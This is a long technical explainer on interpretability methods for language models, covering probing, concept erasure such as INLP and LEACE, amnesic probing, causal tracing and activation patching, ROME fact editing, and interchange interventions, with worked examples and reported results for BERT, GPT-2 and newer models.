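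Real sentences are messy, so Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task. Each example was a pair of strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the right answer was "yes" if both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter of some strings and tested whether a probe could tell which strings contained one. The LSTM learned the task perfectly in every version. Guessing would give the probe 50.2% accuracy.

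| Which strings contain a *c* | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Half of all strings, at random | 90.3 |
| The first string, if it begins with *a* | 93.6 |
| Any string that begins with *a* | 91.1 |
| Both strings, whenever the answer is "yes" | 100.0 |

In the first version, *c* was pure noise, yet the probe still found it 90% of the time. Training didn't push the LSTM to encode or discard *c*. Smaller LSTMs retained less of it. In the last version, both *c* and the first letters perfectly predicted the answer, so the probe's 100% accuracy doesn't show which of them the LSTM relied on.

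### Erasing a property

A more direct test of use is to remove the property from the activations and run the rest of the model on what is left. Take the linear probe for subject number, with its score *w · h* + *b*. The researcher subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

*h′* = *h* − (*w · h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If *w* is (1, 1) and *h* is (3, 1), then *w · h* is 4 and ‖*w*‖² is 2, so *h′* is (1, −1). The dot product of *w* and *h′* is 0, as it is for any activation edited this way, so the probe now gives every sentence the score *b*. If the model relied on the same direction as the probe, it should get worse at choosing verbs.

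A new probe trained on the edited activations will often find another direction that still predicts grammatical number. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction, until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. This can take many rounds. Lasri and colleagues removed between 17 and 70 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, depending on the layer, to erase information about whether a noun is singular or plural.

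Each extra direction may take other information with it. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, least-squares concept erasure, that calculates the smallest sufficient edit in one step. For a property with two values, the formula comes to this:

*h′* = *h* − [ *δ* · Σ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) / (*δ* · Σ⁻¹*δ*) ] *δ*

Here *μ* is the average activation, and *δ* is the average for plural sentences minus the average for singular ones. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. The general formula also covers properties with more than two values and covariance matrices that have no inverse. The edit moves each activation along *δ*, which makes the plural and singular averages equal.

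Every linear probe fails if the classes have equal average activations. The usual training losses are convex, so a linear probe's loss on the real activations is at least as high as it would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. If the averages are equal, the probe can therefore do no better than giving every sentence the same score. *LEACE* also proves that linear probes fail completely only if the averages are equal, and that no other edit of this form changes the activations less, as measured by mean squared distance.

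The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readouts. If a model encodes grammatical number by whether two units have the same sign, the average activations for singular and plural sentences are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even some linear scores remain informative if researchers measure them by AUROC. For example, if three singular sentences score 0, 0 and 3, and three plural ones score 1 each, both averages are 1, but the plural sentence scores higher in two-thirds of singular-plural pairs.

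### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They erased six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final layer. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

As one control, they removed the same number of random directions, a test Lasri and colleagues later copied. As a second, they gave the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. They took restored accuracy as a sign that the missing label was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

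| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
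| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused at this layer. Probes found them with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure (a rank correlation of about 0.09), though six properties are too few for that figure to mean much.

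Erasing part-of-speech information did hurt BERT's predictions. With the coarser tags, it lowered accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the drop was mostly in function words. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

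The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. They conclude that BERT needs these labels to predict words, but erasing them removed 738 of the 768 directions in its representations, and removing 738 random directions hurt its predictions nearly as much. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

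Belinkov contrasts these findings with those of Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe to improve an LSTM's handling of agreement. The results are compatible, because a probe can find information that one model uses and another doesn't. Belinkov also cites work in which properties with shorter codelengths were more likely to guide a model's predictions, so ease of extraction may be a better sign than probe accuracy that a model uses a property.

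### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Removing random directions is a fair control for the size of an edit, but it doesn't address the possibility that the probe's direction includes features that are merely correlated with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use such features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

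Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second is 2 for men and −2 for women. In the training data, all the surgeons are men, (1, 2), and all the nurses are women, (−1, −2). A probe for gender could use the second number alone, but common training methods favour the probe that separates the groups by the widest margin. Here that probe points along (1, 2), so it also depends on profession. Projecting out that direction turns both activations into (0, 0). A classifier that used only the first number can then no longer tell surgeons from nurses. Under amnesic probing, this would count as evidence that the classifier used gender.

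Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would reveal the mistake. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, removing a random direction would barely affect the information about profession. Giving the gender label back would restore accuracy, because gender predicts profession perfectly in these data.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on three text-classification tasks and an artificial one. As the correlation between the task and the unwanted property rose, INLP removed more of the features the task needed, until the classifiers did no better than chance. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a probe relies entirely on other features, so the first projection damages those features and leaves the target property intact.

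The proof applies only when the accompanying features predict the label for the cases closest to the probe's boundary. Researchers can make that less likely by training on data where the properties are uncorrelated, as Klein did. Switching to LEACE doesn't solve the problem, because LEACE makes all the averages equal and so also removes any average difference in profession between men and women. A later variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses, prevents linear probes from detecting the erased property while preserving the activations' covariance with the task label.

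### Redundant copies

An edit can also miss the information that the model uses. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, imagine an activation with two copies of a sentence's syntactic structure. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other, an edit guided by the probe changes the wrong copy, so the output stays the same.

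BERT seems to store syntax redundantly. Tucker and colleagues estimated how much its activations reveal about each word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The first 384 numbers carried 2.2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the other 384 carried 2.6, but all 768 together carried only 2.7.

To solve this problem, the researchers used dropout probes. During training, they hid a different random part of the activation from the probe in each batch, so that it could not depend on a single copy of the information. They then adjusted activations in small steps until the probe's output matched a chosen parse of an ambiguous sentence. An earlier study had done this with ordinary probes on a BERT model trained to answer questions, and had found no sign that the model used syntax. With dropout probes, the model's answers clearly shifted towards the chosen parse on inputs such as "I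 saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?"

The dropout probes were worse at parsing than ordinary ones, so the most accurate probe is not always the best guide for an intervention. Even edits guided by dropout probes changed the predictions of two BERT models trained for natural language inference by at most one percentage point. But both models answered "entailment" to every test prompt, with or without edits, so this is a poor test of whether they use syntax.

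INLP is less vulnerable to redundant copies within an activation, because it keeps training new probes until none can predict the property. It can still miss copies at other positions in the sentence.

### How complete and how precise are the edits?

An ideal edit changes the target property completely and leaves everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how close six methods came to this ideal in BERT. The target was the grammatical number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the grammatical number of another noun just before the verb. They trained separate validation probes on data where the two properties were uncorrelated and applied them to the edited activations.

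If an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, its completeness is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". For erasure, completeness is 1 if the probe gives each answer a probability of 50%, and 0 if it is certain of either. Selectivity is 1 if the edit leaves the probe's output for the other noun unchanged, and lower the more that output shifts. Hewitt and Liang use the term differently. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (*C*) and selectivity (*S*), 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is low if either one is low. The table gives results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

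| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the number, using INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses the number, using an MLP probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but did more damage to the other noun's number. FGSM and two similar methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

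The low scores for erasure are hard to interpret. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, so a poor choice of directions can't explain the difference. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasing number at all, because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes weren't trained on activations without one. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one answer a probability of about 83% on average. But a probe that was confident and wrong half the time would score just as badly, even though no information about number would be left. BERT's later layers weren't trained on such activations either, so some of the damage from erasure may come from how unusual the activations are.

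*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares a newer method, HDMI, with AlterRep and two gradient-based methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. HDMI achieved perfect completeness, and it had higher reliability than the other methods on all but one set of sentences.

### Where BERT stores number and where it uses it

Lasri and colleagues learned more from erasure by repeating it at every layer and at two positions. They hid the verb from BERT and used INLP to erase grammatical number at either the subject or the hidden verb's position. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's agreement accuracy fell.

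| Layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased at the subject | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased at the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions reduced performance by at most one point at any of these layers. The losses are therefore good evidence that BERT uses something in the erased directions, first at the subject and later at the verb. It is probably using grammatical number rather than a feature that accompanies it, but this is harder to prove. It would help to show that the same edit leaves the grammatical number of other nouns intact, which Canby and colleagues' selectivity metric measures.

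Researchers also have to erase the directions that the model uses at the position they are testing. Lasri and colleagues trained a probe on nouns and visible verbs together, and it could also decode number almost perfectly at the hidden verb. But erasing the directions found with this mixed data had little effect there. BERT evidently gets the hidden verb's number from other directions, even though the erased ones predict it.

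At layer 8, erasing number at the subject lowers accuracy by 4 points, and erasing it at the verb has no effect. BERT must still have the number somewhere, because it goes on to choose the right verb, so neither result shows that it hardly needs number at that layer. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject in layers 6 to 10, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but it fell by about 40 when they stopped every position from attending to the subject in layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words, which still hold it when a researcher erases it at the subject or the verb.

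Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model may have another copy of the information, store it in a nonlinear form that the edit leaves alone, or make up for the loss in later layers. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of such recovery when they erased part-of-speech information from visible words in BERT's first seven layers. Probes on later layers could still decode the tags, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Concept scrubbing, a procedure from *LEACE*, can make a null result more convincing by erasing the property at every layer in turn, so that later layers have less chance to restore it. If a model still performs as well after that, it probably doesn't need the property in linear form, though it could be using a nonlinear version.

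## How does causal tracing locate what a model uses?

Erasing a property leaves the model with activations that lack something every real sentence has. In activation patching, researchers instead take an activation from the model's run on one input and insert it into a run on another, so the replacement is at least a value that the model computed itself. Causal tracing is the best-known version of this method, and researchers have used it mostly to look for where language models store facts.

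### Three runs

Causal tracing can compare two inputs that differ only in whether the subject is plural or singular, such as "The authors near the senator" and "The author near the senator". By convention, the first is called the clean input and the second the corrupted input, even though the second contains no error. The score is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

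1. In the clean run, the model reads the first sentence and the researcher saves its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the second sentence, and the logit difference is −2.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the second sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say layer 8 at "senator", with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual. Suppose the logit difference is now 1.5.

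The patch has recovered this share of the difference between the first two runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3.5 / 5 = 0.7

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales its results this way, so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result. The share can also fall outside that range. A patched score of −3 would give a share of −0.2, which means the clean activation pushed the model towards the wrong verb. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and position and plot the shares as a heat map.

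A share of 0.7 means that patching the site restores 70% of the difference, not that the site holds 70% of the information. Shares from different sites needn't add up to 1. The residual stream at each layer includes what earlier layers wrote to it, so several layers in a row can each restore most of the difference. A patch at the last layer and final position always restores all of it, because the model computes its output from that vector alone.

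Patching also detects only the components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. A head that signals an upcoming verb does the same thing in both sentences, so it won't show up. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this as the method's main advantage, because the researcher can choose what to vary. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while using activations from an Italian translation reveals the parts that track the language.

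### Restoring and breaking

The example above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that context. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions denoising and noising, and stress that they are not symmetric.

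Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb. The table shows the logit difference after patching head A alone, assuming the clean and corrupted scores are still 3 and −2.

| How the heads combine | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 3 | 3 |
| The model needs both | −2 | −2 |

If either head is enough, restoring A fixes the verb, but corrupting A leaves the verb correct because B still works. A researcher who ran only the corruption test would conclude that A is irrelevant. If the model needs both heads, restoring A does nothing because B is still corrupted, so a researcher who ran only the restoration test would miss A's role. This second row is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, that if restoring an activation leaves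 the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

Real models contain redundant pairs of this kind. Some heads do little until a researcher disables another head, then perform part of that head's function. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in one study these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original head still had a noticeable effect, but one much smaller than the head's actual contribution.

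Restoring an activation also restores the effects of everything upstream that contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by producing "Prize". If the corrupted input is two random words, restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", but restoring only the head is not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or the vector for "Peace" in a clean run breaks the prediction, so corrupting activations in a clean run finds the whole mechanism.

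To see how components connect, researchers use path patching, in which the new activation reaches only one chosen later component. It can distinguish a head that affects the output through a second head from one that affects it directly. Sweeps over a large model are expensive, since every site needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes, estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

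estimated effect = (*h*_clean − *h*_corrupted) · (gradient of the score with respect to *h*)

The gradient comes from the corrupted run. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from one value to the other, so researchers normally check the largest effects with real patches.

### Tracing facts through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. To corrupt a prompt, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. They repeated this with ten noise samples per prompt.

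They measured effects in the probability of the correct answer, *o*:

total effect = *P*_clean(*o*) − *P*_corrupted(*o*)

indirect effect of a site = *P*_patched(*o*) − *P*_corrupted(*o*)

Vig and colleagues had used these quantities to study gender bias. Meng and colleagues left out the direct effect, which passes through everything except the chosen site, because it was noisy and uninformative.

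Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector recovered much of this loss at two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15.

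They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs had an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues found further evidence for the MLPs' role by restoring the residual stream at one layer as before, but holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now did little, while restoring a later one worked about as well as before. The answer must therefore depend on what the MLPs in between do with the subject. Holding attention at its corrupted values made no comparable difference.

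They inferred from these results that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorized about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

To test this, they built an editor called ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. It treats the matrix *W* as a lookup table that turns a key vector *k*, standing for the subject, into a value vector *Wk*, standing for what the model knows about it. ROME first searches for a value *v* that would make the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. It then makes this change:

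*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other lookups as small as possible. In a test with 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL almost always preferred the new answer, and did so on 96.4% of reworded prompts. It still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the model stores facts there.

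That conclusion goes beyond what the tracing shows, because causal tracing changes activations, while a stored fact is a property of the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise notes that activation patching shows where information takes effect while the model runs, which may not be where the parameters that produced it are. The pattern also has exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" for Windows Media Player and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died.

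### How the set-up changes the map

Causal tracing involves several technical choices, including what to replace activations with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers use many different values, including noise and zeros, and haven't agreed on which is best. Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter by repeating the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts.

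Causal tracing results can depend on how the input is corrupted. One study compared adding noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for another of the same length, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. When the researchers restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replacement. Across window sizes (the number of layers restored at once), the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

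Noise removes the subject without replacing it, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that it also disrupts the model's normal processing by producing off-distribution activations. They recommend replacement where possible, but they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. When they traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, by a factor of up to four.

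Meng and colleagues tried other kinds of noise and saw the same pattern, with smaller effects. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular noise distribution, but it may still depend on using noise at all.

The same experiment can give a different map of effects depending on whether the metric is probability or logit difference. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects at the last subject token over all layers and divided that by the sum for the subject's middle tokens.

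| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has by far the largest effect when researchers measure effects by probability. Its lead is only slight when they use logit difference instead, and it falls behind when they also corrupt the input with noise. Its special role therefore depends partly on the choice of probability as the metric.

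One reason is that probability doesn't rise in proportion to logits. Suppose "are" and "is" were the only two possible words, and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −6, the probability of "are" rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. If it starts at −1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. The component adds the same amount to the logit difference in both cases, but the second effect looks about 30 times as large when measured by probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss components that make the right answer less likely. In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda missed a harmful head because the corrupted model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.03, so patching the head could lower it by 0.03 at most.

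They recommend logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, who also point out that a patch can raise it without restoring the relevant information. In the agreement example, a patch that erased the model's preference between the two verbs would bring the logit difference from −2 to 0, a recovered share of 2/5, or 0.4, even if it carried no information about number. Looking at the two logits separately can help reveal this. Accuracy is less suitable for exploring a model because a patch that moves the logit difference from −0.1 to 0.1 counts in full, while a much larger move from −2 to −0.1 doesn't count at all.

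Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time because restoring one wasn't enough. Zhang and Nanda patched each layer separately and added up the effects, with the original study's noise corruption and probability metric. The separate effects had only a weak peak, near layer 15. Patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the corresponding sums. This may be because a restored window also blocks corrupted information from entering between its layers, or because the layers do something together that none can do alone. In either case, the result applies to the whole window, so a peak plotted at layer 17 isn't evidence that layer 17 itself is special.

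The results also depend on which tokens researchers corrupt. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found three heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of them when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three under nearly every combination of method and metric when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead.

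### The same site in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing with the original noise method on 17 models, including models more widely used today. In GPT and Llama models, the tracing again pointed to the MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had a larger effect than the MLPs.

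When Choe and colleagues ran a second test, holding those attention layers at their corrupted values, the restored effect hardly shrank, which conflicted with the first result. They concluded that this test fails to suppress attention properly and instead set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, which again indicated that attention was important. They may be right, but redundancy would also produce the first disagreement, since restoring attention can be sufficient even if it isn't necessary. They attribute the difference between model families to architecture, but the families also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

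*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) casts some doubt on the exception. It traces facts in four models, including two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early site was in the MLPs at the last subject token, and early attention made only a secondary contribution in the Qwen model. Turning off the MLPs identified the same layers, as did a gradient-based method. The MLP site is therefore not limited to GPT-2 or to models that predict the next word, but its importance relative to attention in Qwen models is still disputed.

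Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of alternatives, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) picks the best site using one set of facts and then tests it on another, which Meng and colleagues did not do for their heat maps. The chosen layers, 44 in a Qwen3 model and 19 in Mixtral, still restored facts in the new set. But layer 21 in Mixtral did slightly better than layer 19 on the new facts (0.496 against 0.457), so the evidence supports a band of middle layers rather than a single layer. One expert in the Qwen3 model restored facts better than a comparable control expert, but the chosen expert in Mixtral did no better than its control. The effect in Mixtral depended on the whole group of experts that had processed the token.

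### Does tracing show where to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with how well ROME could insert a false answer at that layer. They measured success by the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

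At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, tracing effects and rewrite scores were slightly negatively correlated (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

That comparison alone is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five kinds of edit, each with four methods. The table shows the most explained variance that tracing added with any method, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

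| Edit | Aim | Largest gain in explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Insert a false answer | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when the subject is noisy | 0.032 |

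For tracing reversal with ROME, the choice of layer accounted for only 29% of the variance, and adding the tracing results explained just 1.5 points more. Tracing did best on fact forcing, which has no practical use and was designed by the researchers to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Setting activations to zero instead of restoring them predicted edits no better. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either.

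This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that edits work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects, because they averaged over facts before comparing layers. A middle layer can be a good place to edit on average even if the layer where the tracing effect peaks for a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit that fact.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the result. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others, so a fact may be stored in some layers even though many could store it. This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues also argue more generally that tracing shows where a representation carries information about the answer, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. If so, a successful edit is not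 evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited location, and ROME's success does little to confirm the storage hypothesis.

Layers may also be too coarse a unit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) presents an editing method that selects individual neurons. Among methods that locate a fact before changing it, this one was the most successful at inserting new answers and did the least damage to unrelated facts. Methods based on causal tracing often changed similar facts by mistake. Finer localization may well improve editing, but by Hase and colleagues' argument, better editing wouldn't show that the chosen neurons had stored the fact.

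The layer that tracing picks out may also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in models, gives an example in which tracing put the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one wording and at layers 12 and 20 for two others. For the Space Needle, the layer shifted from 18 to 14. Two facts are only an illustration, but if such shifts are common, the peak for one prompt would be a poor predictor of the best layer for an edit that has to work on every wording.

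In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation based on how many layers are needed to retrieve a fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer whose activations at the name were enough to produce the answer, by copying those activations into all later layers and checking that the model still answered "German". Then they searched for the smallest set of layers up to that point that still led to the right answer. They passed the name's representation directly from one chosen layer to the next, and filled the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary.

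For most facts, the answer was available by the early-to-middle layers, consistent with the earlier tracing results. But the model needed several layers to reach it, and these were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative route that was longer and ended deeper in the model. On this account, no single layer holds the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds if it changes a step the computation needs, whether or not the knowledge is stored there.

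Their results fit both the weak effects of single MLP layers and ROME's success at so many depths. The evidence for alternative routes is less direct than the evidence for gaps, because the model doesn't use those routes when it runs normally. The procedure also gives layers inputs they would never otherwise receive, so it shows which layers can produce the answer under those conditions, but not necessarily which ones the model normally uses.

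## Can a direction in activation space be tested causally?

Patching an activation replaces everything in it, so if patching layer 8 at "senators" changes the verb, the cause could be grammatical number or anything else that differs between the two runs. A linear probe picks out a single direction, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the model uses that direction. Researchers can combine the two methods by patching only the part of the activation that lies along one direction.

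### Swapping a variable

In an interchange intervention, the model reads one input, the base, while the researcher sets part of its internal state to the value it had on another input, the source. This is a form of activation patching in which the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows and uses it to predict the output after every swap.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is (A, B, C, D), where neither pair matches, and the source input is (E, E, F, F), where both do. The correct answer is "true" for both inputs. If the researcher replaces the base's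 result for the first pair with the source's, the algorithm has one match and one mismatch, so it answers "false". A network that follows this algorithm should also answer "false" when the researcher swaps the corresponding part of its activations. If it does, it can't simply be copying the source's answer, because neither input gives "false" on its own.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree on every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it correctly describes what the network does under these interventions as well as in ordinary runs. Ordinary runs alone can't distinguish between algorithms that solve the task, because all of them give the same answers.

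For subject-verb agreement, the simplest algorithm has one variable, the subject's number. Swapping the source's value into the base should change the base's verb form to the source's. This test is weaker than the one with pairs, because a direction that encoded the model's final choice of verb form, rather than the subject's number, would also pass.

### Swapping along one direction

Let *h*_base and *h*_source be the two activations at the same site, and let *a* be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The one-dimensional interchange is

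*h′* = *h*_base + (*a · h*_source − *a · h*_base) *a*

Erasure removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. The interchange replaces it with the source's part.

Suppose *a* is (0.6, 0.8). The base, "The author near the senators", has the activation (2, 1), and the source, "The authors near the senators", has (−5, 0). Then *a · h*_base is 2 and *a · h*_source is −3, so the formula subtracts 5 times *a*, or (3, 4), from the base, which gives (−1, −3). This new activation has the source's value, −3, along *a* and keeps the base's value, 1, along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). If the model uses the value along *a* to determine the subject's number, it should now give "are" a higher probability than "is".

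Researchers work with directions because a network need not store each variable in its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues show this with a two-neuron network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. The network adds the neurons' values and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8. The neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). If an intervention on the (0, 1) run replaces the network's representation of the first input with the one from the (1, 1) run, the answer should become "true". Copying only the first neuron's value gives a sum of 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Copying the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives 1.88, so it answers "true".

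### Learning the direction from the output

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by trying out swaps on the model. It begins with a random *a*, applies the interchange to many pairs of sentences, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts *a* to reduce this total:

−Σ log *p*(source's answer | base, after the swap)

DAS keeps the model's weights fixed. If the algorithm has several variables, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and gives each variable its own block of the rotated dimensions. The right answer for each swap is the algorithm's output.

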